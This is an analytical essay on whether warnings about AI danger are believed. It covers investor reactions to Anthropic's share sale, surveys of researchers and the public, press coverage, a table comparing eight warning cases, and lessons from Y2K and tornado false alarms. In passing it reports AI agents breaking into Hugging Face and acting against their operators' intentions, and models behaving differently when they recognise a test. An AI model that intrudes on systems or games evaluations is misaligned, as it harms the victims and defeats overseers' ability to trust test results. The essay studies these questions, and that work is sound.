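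People who paid $83 or more may still have believed the warning, because believing it gives an investor little reason to avoid the shares. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and is choosing between Anthropic's shares and a government bond. If everyone dies, both are worthless to her, so she will compare how they would do in the other 90% of cases, just as a sceptic would. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and bonds.

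After a smaller disaster, such as another break-in, a lawsuit or a ban would hurt Anthropic's shareholders much more than people who hold government bonds, so the share price should reflect what investors expect of such events. But it also reflects what they expect of Anthropic's sales, its computing costs and interest rates, and nobody can separate these effects using the price alone. Belief in the warning could even raise the price, since a model powerful enough to be dangerous may also be powerful enough to earn a great deal. An investor who believes in both the danger and the profits might therefore pay the same as one who doubts both.

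Many buyers did not need an opinion on the question. Funds that track a stock index buy whatever the index contains, and the research firm Intropic estimated that they would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX says in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) that some investors may not have wanted to miss a rare opportunity. The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026) reports that individual investors put about $772 million into the shares on the first day, the most for any debut since Vanda Research's records began in 2012.

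The timing of changes in Anthropic's valuation does not show whether investors took the warning seriously either. Newspapers reported the draft in late September, before there was a public share price whose sudden fall could have been some evidence that they did. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers still valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. They cut their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and again after technology shares fell on 5 November. There is also another possible explanation for the jump in the share price on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the safety delay. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the delay as bad news for the shares, alongside the good news that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic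 to its global indexes, which would oblige more funds to buy the shares.

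## What surveys and media studies show about belief in the warnings

Most AI researchers who answer surveys about AI risk think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, though about half put the chance at 10% or more. In a 2025 poll, just over half of American adults said AI was likely to destroy humanity. These figures are less precise than they look because they depend heavily on how the questions are worded and who chooses to reply.

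### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. According to its *FAQ*, it writes to every author it can reach from leading publication venues, pays participants and does not mention risk in the invitation. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, so they cannot have been reacting to Claude Mythos Preview or the break-in at Hugging Face. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which gives the results, came out in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for slower development. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) (Hungarian for "It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

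One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, but the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high estimates. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". But researchers who disagree about the probability may still agree about precautions. James Koppel, who signed the 2023 pause letter, thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

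| Survey taken | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similar disaster | Year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

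Although the median doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, the mean rose by only about two percentage points, from the 16.2% that Kestin and Soares (2026) give for 2023 in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when slightly more than half of them choose 10% or higher. In 2023, AI Impacts found that between a third and a half chose 10% or higher, depending on the question, and in the latest survey 51% did.

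In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought that AI able to outperform people was more likely to have good results than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad result at 5% or more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), another survey, found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in 2016.

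The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers after the break-ins of summer 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Romanian for "Researchers warn of AI's biggest risk") reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, though with a sample this small, that figure has a margin of error of about nine points in either direction. But 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers came from how people would use it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.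 He may be describing the same survey and combining those who wanted to slow development with those who wanted to stop it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more alarming figures for a much nearer date. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see how the others reasoned and then revise their answers. The panel thought 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. The experts thought five risks would still exceed 10% with practical safeguards.

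These figures are compatible with the AI Impacts surveys because the panel used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. A million deaths would count, but so would $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, no risk came close to a majority, with 26.8% including weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% including the centralisation of power.

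### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts gives randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of the same question. In 2023, the median answer to the general question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or disempowerment was 5%. For a version that counted only cases resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster with any cause. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows that wording alone can double the median.

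Forecasts of when AI will outperform people depend even more on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should be much closer together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap of more than 69 years for the 2023 survey.

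Another study suggests that people may say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that only one study has found such a large effect. The reply makes sense about rounding, but many people may have no settled estimate, in which case the form of the question would partly determine their answer.

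Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the extinction question was framed. AI Impacts says that half of the respondents first saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. It does accept that nobody knows how much of the 10% refers to everyone dying, because the question combines extinction with "severe disempowerment". Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, and AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small share. A headline that reports the result as a 10% chance of extinction therefore overstates it.

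The surveys provide poor estimates of the danger, but better evidence about what researchers believe. Many hundreds of published researchers, not just a few company insiders, take extinction seriously, and the concern appears in every version of the question.

### Who replies, and who has thought about it

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers were more willing to take part, the survey would exaggerate the field's concern. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, Paul Christiano considered whether researchers worried about the risk might have been three times as likely to answer as the others. If that were true of the latest survey, the share of the field who put the chance at 10% or more would be about 26% instead of 51%.

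AI Impacts has some evidence that the true distortion is smaller. In 2023 it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than people. Only about 10% said that this was a particular interest. Respondents who had thought about it little or very little gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to complete a 15-minute survey because of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, also found that most groups responded at similar rates. One exception was people who had been undergraduates in Asia, who gave higher estimates of the risk. Their lower response rate made the field look less worried than it was.

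Researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. This limits how well the survey can test what Coxon and Evan Hubinger said about beliefs inside Anthropic. It shows that researchers outside the companies share their concern, but it cannot show how common that concern is inside them.

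If researchers doubted the warnings mainly because they did not know the arguments, those who had thought least about the subject should have given much lower estimates in the 2023 survey. They gave the same median, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or only slightly higher estimates. This test is imperfect, since a person can think often about the social effects of AI without having studied why a system might resist shutdown. A better survey would ask researchers to explain such arguments and compare how well they understood them with the estimates they gave.

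Interviews with insiders may not show what insiders in general believe. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (Czech for "There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at large AI laboratories") describes filmed conversations with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the series, found people through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI laboratory pays her.

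### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Koçak and colleagues studied why people disagree, which survey percentages do not show, by analysing 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models from DeepSeek and Anthropic separately broke each guest's arguments into conclusions and premises, and an OpenAI model combined their results. The models labelled each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also filled in premises the speaker had left unsaid.

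The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. This gave 9,182 pairs for existential risk, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. Within those pairs, the researchers used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. If people disagreed equally about every kind of premise, each kind's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises.

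| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk were about causes and forecasts. Only about a ninth were about values, which is not surprising, since both sides think extinction would be terrible. Pessimists typically argued that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people, or that technology would outpace human oversight. Optimists replied that there was no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that a designed machine would lack the drives that evolution gave animals. The main dispute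 about jobs was whether new work would replace the old, as it had after earlier inventions.

The guests did argue about values when they discussed friendship with chatbots. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, questioned whether comfort from a machine was worth as much as comfort from a person, without disputing figures showing that a chatbot made people less lonely. More data would not settle that question, though it could settle a disagreement about a forecast.

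Nearly a fifth of the root disagreements over existential risk are about present facts, so better evidence about today's models could resolve some of them. The models that sorted the disagreements may also have made mistakes. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but they did not check the later step of deciding which disagreements were fundamental. Podcast guests may also conceal their values or financial interests. However, the finding has some support from a separate project, which brought opposing experts together for months and also traced their disagreement to causes and forecasts rather than morals.

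### What the public believes

In October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of people losing control of it. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

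The YouGov poll does not show that the public is more worried than the researchers, because it offered verbal choices while AI Impacts asked for a number. One person may call a 10% chance "somewhat likely", and another may use the phrase only for 60%.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 possible effects of AI, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts thought these developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The two groups largely agreed about medical diagnosis and criminal use, but differed over letting AI decide legal cases or political questions. The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging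 whether a development was good overall. Part of the gap therefore concerns how much risk is acceptable, and more information about AI might not close it.

Világgazdaság's *A munkánkat féltjük tőle, de az MI több mumusnál* (2026) (Hungarian for "We fear for our jobs, but AI is more than a bogeyman") cites a September 2026 Gallup survey in which 27% of American workers feared that technology would make their job obsolete, a record and about twice the share in 2017. This is about half the share who told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity, but the questions are not comparable because Gallup asked about respondents' own jobs and YouGov asked about humanity as a whole.

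People can also agree that a disaster is likely without worrying about it much. A 2023 study by Elsey and Moss, cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that Americans worried more about practical matters such as losing their jobs than about existential risk. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments likewise rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. These findings are older than the YouGov poll, so opinion may have shifted, but they are consistent with that poll, which found both widespread pessimism and satisfied chatbot users.

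Supporting regulation is different from believing the warnings. A person who cares only about fraud or privacy can want strict rules, and someone who fears extinction may think that no government can prevent it. Elsey and Moss found that many Americans wanted rules for AI, although on the whole they expected it to do more good than harm. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, and 70% agreed with it, according to Kestin and Soares, though agreeing with it does not imply support for any particular law.

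None of these results shows whether people think AI companies are sincere. Someone could tell YouGov that AI will probably destroy humanity and still think Anthropic says so to attract investors. To find out how many people accept the publicity objection, a pollster would have to ask separately whether the danger is real and why the companies talk about it. It would also help to show the same warning to three groups, attributing it to a company for one, a professor for another and a former employee for the third.

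### A survey before and after a talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and a short discussion with the audience followed. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after the event.

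Kestin and Soares asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% afterwards, which the researchers report as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range. The mean, calculated the same way, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher range and 6 gave a lower one.

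| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher estimate afterwards | Gave a lower estimate afterwards | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers changed their minds most, though before the talk their estimates did not differ significantly from those of people who knew the subject well. That similarity agrees with the AI Impacts finding that unfamiliarity explains little of the doubt. The newcomers' change of mind also shows that people who know little about the subject may be easy to persuade. The "expert" row is very weak evidence because only two people in it changed their answers, and attendees described their own expertise.

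The audience was far from typical. People who spend an evening at an event for a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, only about 40% agreed. Some attendees may also have raised their estimates because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and knew what answer he hoped for. Soares gave the talk and also wrote up the results with one other person. Nobody surveyed a similar group that heard a sceptic, or asked the audience again a month later. The study is reasonable evidence that one talk can raise concern for an evening among people willing to listen, but it cannot show how the general public would respond.

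### How the press covers AI

The Harvard audience heard from Soares directly, but most people learn about the warnings from the news. Studies of the coverage disagree about its tone, partly because they cover different years and publications. Brauner and colleagues summarise several of them. In 2017, Fast and Horvitz examined three decades of the *New York Times* and found more optimism than pessimism about AI, with a sharp rise in interest after 2009. Another team concluded that news reports tend to emphasise AI's benefits, play down its risks and describe it as superior to people.

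Sanguinetti and Palomo reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2024, using an "AI anxiety index" to compare newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Coverage had increased and become more negative, and it often presented AI as an opaque, independent force beyond human control. An analysis of the technology magazine *WIRED* found that both positive and negative language had become stronger. The studies are compatible if the press was mostly enthusiastic until 2022 and has since become more extreme in both directions, though they used different methods and none covers 2026.

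Coverage that describes AI as an independent force may encourage readers to see a mind behind fluent text, a mistake Bender and colleagues warned about. But after the break-ins of summer 2026, a journalist who reports that AI can act against its operators' intentions is not necessarily exaggerating.

These studies mostly measure tone and themes, so they do not settle Emily Bender's complaint about whom journalists treat as experts. Neri and Cozman came closer in 2019, when they argued that experts' statements do much to shape which AI risks the public notices, and that concern about existential risk may owe more to those statements than to actual incidents. That was a fair description at the time, when there had been few incidents to report, but since July 2026 reporters have also had the Hugging Face attack to cover.

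Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article suggests that companies still supply much of the news. According to the article, people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until two months of events brought their fears to public attention. The events it lists begin with OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which had already reported the attack. The list also includes similar admissions by other developers, the release of GPT-6 Astra, Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate, and statements by Sam Altman and Amodei. Apart from METR's investigation, nearly everything on the list came from an AI company or somebody who worked for one.

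One article cannot establish a pattern, and journalists would have had good reason to report most of these events no matter who announced them. To test whether coverage follows company announcements, researchers could count articles about AI risk in the days before and after each one, and compare the counts with coverage of incidents reported by victims or outside investigators. They could also record whom each article quotes first, and whether the critics it quotes have examined the model or are only responding to the company's claims.

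## The cases compared, and what repetition does and does not prove

The table compares the eight cases. Its cost column covers what speakers gave up or risked by giving the warning or acting on it.

| Case | Speaker | Claimed danger | Evidence offered | Outside check | Cost to the speaker | Main objection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Hand-picked samples | Studies by chosen partners; copies built by others | Goodwill among researchers | Publicity | Full release after nine months; misuse came later, mostly with better models |
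| Pause letter and extinction statement, 2023 | Researchers; company heads signed only the statement | From propaganda to extinction | Argument and expert opinion | None for the forecasts | Very little | Distraction | No pause |
| SB 1047 and later rules, 2024–2026 | California legislators, researchers, some companies | Mass casualties, major cyberattacks | Arguments about future models | None for the danger | Rules on their own business, for companies in favour | Regulatory capture | A veto, then a milder law |
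| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Cyberattacks | Test results; a few published flaws | British government tests; Mozilla; curl | Delayed sales | Publicity | Tiers of access; harm from open release unknown |
| Break-ins by AI agents, 2026 | Hugging Face, the developers, the press | Loss of control | Records of real intrusions | METR and Redwood Research; the victims | Embarrassment | Ordinary security failure | More disclosures; pauses in training |
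| Employees' warnings, 2023–2026 | Current and former staff | Extinction; models nobody can contain | First-hand accounts, personal estimates | Leaked contracts; little on the models | From almost nothing to a job or shares | No evidence shown | OpenAI changed its exit agreements; calls for new laws |
| Calls to slow down, 2026 | Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI | Self-improvement that outruns control | Company data; the break-ins | METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed | Weeks of lost training | Marketing; helping China | A voluntary accord; no binding limit |
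| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | Anthropic | Weapons, misbehaving models, existential risk | Disclosed incidents | Legal liability, but no new test | Lawsuits over false statements | Legal routine or sales pitch | A record share sale |

The evidence improved greatly between 2019 and 2026, but outsiders mostly checked what the models could do or how the companies had behaved. Warnings of extinction rest on argument and personal judgement, as they did in 2023.

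Most speakers sacrificed little. The exceptions were employees who gave up jobs or shares and the companies that delayed their own training in late 2026. The speakers who sacrificed most did not always have the best evidence. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up his job but offered much less evidence than Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

Critics could raise the publicity objection in almost every case. It is weakest for the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim announced first. That case is also unusual because harm came before anyone had given the victim a specific warning. The false-alarm objection starts from the fact that none of the other warnings has been followed by a catastrophe.

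### How much should past alarms count?

Parmy Olson briefly made the objection when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, she recalled that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous and then released it, "and nothing happened" except that people became more curious about OpenAI. She still found Anthropic's evidence unsettling and said it was hard to judge without access to the model. The columnist Jones draws the much stronger conclusion from a similar history that there is no reason to believe the next warning.

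Olson is right about the months after GPT-2's release, but misuse came later, so the episode is better evidence that the warning came too early than that the danger was imaginary.

Weather forecasters use a stricter definition of a false alarm. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the stated period (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*). Few of the AI warnings could fail this test, because they seldom predict a particular event by a particular date. Unlike with tornado warnings, people therefore cannot calculate what share of them have been false.

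A listener may still have concluded that AI companies warn too readily. An example with invented numbers shows how much this should matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a company warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones. It issues 90 justified warnings and 540 unjustified ones, so a model it warns about has a 90 in 630 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%, compared with 10% for new models overall.

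Now suppose the listener concludes from past alarms that the company warns about 80% of harmless models. Unjustified warnings rise to 720, and the chance that a model is dangerous when the company warns about it falls to 90 in 810, or about 11%. The table also includes a company that warns equally often whether or not there is danger, and an independent test that makes few mistakes.

| What the listener learns (invented numbers) | How often this happens if the model is dangerous | How often this happens if it is harmless | Chance of danger afterwards |
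|---|---|---|---|
| A company warns | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| The company warns, and the listener trusts it less | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| A company that warns regardless of the facts does so again | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| An independent test reports danger | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Losing trust in the company removes the warning's effect, but it cannot lower the estimated chance of danger below the original 10%. That would happen only if the company were more likely to warn about a harmless model than a dangerous one. A sceptic who says "they always say that" has a good reason to ignore the warning, but no reason to think the model is safe.

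The company's silence also becomes less reassuring. If it warns about 60% of harmless models, a model it says nothing about has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. If it warns about 80% of them, the chance is 5.3%, because the company is silent about fewer harmless models but just as many dangerous ones.

An independent test matters much more than the company's reputation. If the company warns of danger and the test also finds it, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 60% for the listener who trusts the company more and 53% for the one who trusts it less, provided the company's errors and the test's are independent. If the test finds no danger, that result alone lowers the original 10% to about 1%, which is evidence of safety that distrust of the company cannot provide.

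Real tests are rarely this good, and a reassuring result is less reliable if the model recognised that it was being tested.

### When precautions may have worked

If nothing bad happens after a warning, the danger may have been exaggerated, or people may have prevented the harm. The year 2000 computer problem, known as Y2K, is a famous example. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. People feared that the errors would spread between systems and stop banks, power stations and telephone networks. Governments and companies spent huge sums on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with only minor faults.

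Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory". The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put American spending at about $100 billion and concluded that it had been necessary. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* also credits a massive rewriting of software. But Quiggin, an Australian economist, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted, although the work did prevent some relatively minor problems.

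Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that prepared less. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Many small businesses and schools elsewhere did little. Few of them had serious trouble. If repairs had been the main reason so few systems failed, these places should have done much worse than the United States.

The Senate committee admitted that the lack of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries which started late had learned from those ahead of them and had made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised. Quiggin replies that this is hard to reconcile with the original warning that engineers would have to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia did not wait too, if latecomers could catch up so cheaply.

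The committee also reported that experts in late 1998 and early 1999 had expected 2–3% of embedded chips (small processors inside other equipment) to fail. Tests near the end of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%. So even before the date arrived, there was evidence that one of the most frightening parts of the warning was wrong.

Quiggin has the stronger case about most of the spending, because he can compare places that prepared with places that didn't. His comparison doesn't show that banks or power companies could safely have done nothing, and he accepts that a few systems needed to work without interruption. Both sides were also judging their own earlier positions. The committee had spent almost two years urging people to prepare, while Quiggin had published sceptical articles in 1999.

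He also explains why institutions may overreact. A manager who recommended waiting to see what broke would have received little credit for saving money but a lot of blame for a failure. Recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, because the manager could attribute a quiet new year to the repairs. AI companies face a similar temptation to be too cautious when they restrict a model, but losing sales gives them a reason not to be.

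GPT-2 allows a comparison much like Quiggin's, because no wave of abuse followed in the months after OpenAI released the full model it had withheld. Researchers can't yet make such a comparison for Mythos Preview, but they could if another developer released an equally capable model without safeguards.

### A new model is a new claim

Forecasters issue many tornado warnings about the same kind of event, using similar methods, so their past accuracy is good evidence of how reliable the next warning will be. Successive language models are much less alike. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that GPT-2 produced "passable text at best", while Mythos Preview could write working attacks. The absence of a flood of fake news in 2019 is therefore almost no evidence about whether a model released seven years later can break into a company's network.

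The earlier case is some evidence about the people giving the warning. A listener who thinks Jack Clark was too cautious about GPT-2 can reasonably put slightly less trust in Anthropic, which he later helped to found. In the invented example, that listener would raise their estimate of the share of harmless models that the company warns about, but would not change their estimate of how many models are dangerous.

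Past failures should lower the original 10% if several warnings rest on the same reasoning. Suppose people repeatedly say that the next improvement in AI will overwhelm society's defences, and each time the defences hold. These people are bad at predicting when this will happen, and may have underestimated how well society adapts. Their failures are weaker evidence that the defences will never be overwhelmed, because each new model is more capable than the ones that turned out to be manageable.

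People who give warnings cannot treat every model as completely new either, because then no number of mistakes could count against them. They can avoid this by saying in advance what they expect a model to do, to whom and by when, so that others can tell which part of their reasoning failed.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A false alarm may make people less willing to respond to the next warning, even if it is weak evidence about whether the next danger is real. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most closely for tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. They compare places by false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false.

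Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places). This is a large effect, but casualty figures do not record how people responded to warnings.

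Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of severe weather and found that those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. Their results imply that a ratio 10 percentage points higher reduced the odds of acting by about 18%. But nearly two-thirds of respondents thought false alarms were rare, and their impressions did not reliably match their county's record. The researchers urged caution, since it is unclear whether people were reacting to false alarms at all.

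*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later and larger study, did not find the cry-wolf effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, but respondents guessed 39%. The actual ratio did not predict whether they said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of what the effect predicts. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of 419 people in Japan after a storm in 2023, found no significant effect in either direction.

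Experiments give researchers more control. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, with advice from a computer. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that participants followed the advice less often when 38 of the computer's 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68%) than when 29 of 45 were (64%). The effect was moderate, and Lim and colleagues note that reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Giving people the probability of freezing was more useful.

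Missed dangers can damage trust too. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an online experiment in which participants spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Those who received many false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, regardless of the forecast, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of safety. If people respond to AI companies the same way, they may not believe later reassurances from a company that wrongly played down a danger.

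Together, the studies suggest that false alarms sometimes but not reliably make people less responsive to warnings. The studies are also an imperfect guide to how people respond to warnings about AI. A tornado warning expires quickly and people soon learn whether it was right, while a warning about superintelligence may stay unresolved for years. People also have less reason to suspect the weather service's motives than those of a company warning about AI that it sells. And people can shelter from a storm by themselves, but most can respond to a warning about AI only by supporting a law or changing which products they use.

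Suspicion of motives may matter more than the number of false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35% described one issued without good cause. If a company publishes its evidence and admits its uncertainty, people are more likely to see a failed warning as reasonable.

Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington state, may be a closer comparison than tornado country. It lies below a dam that supplies water to Seattle, so its residents bear a risk for other people's benefit. According to Nautilus, the dam's warning system gave eight false alarms in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, and nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, but the director of the senior centre said the alarms had left her organisation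 better prepared. A crew working on the warning system set off the first alarm, so it was no evidence of whether the dam was sound.
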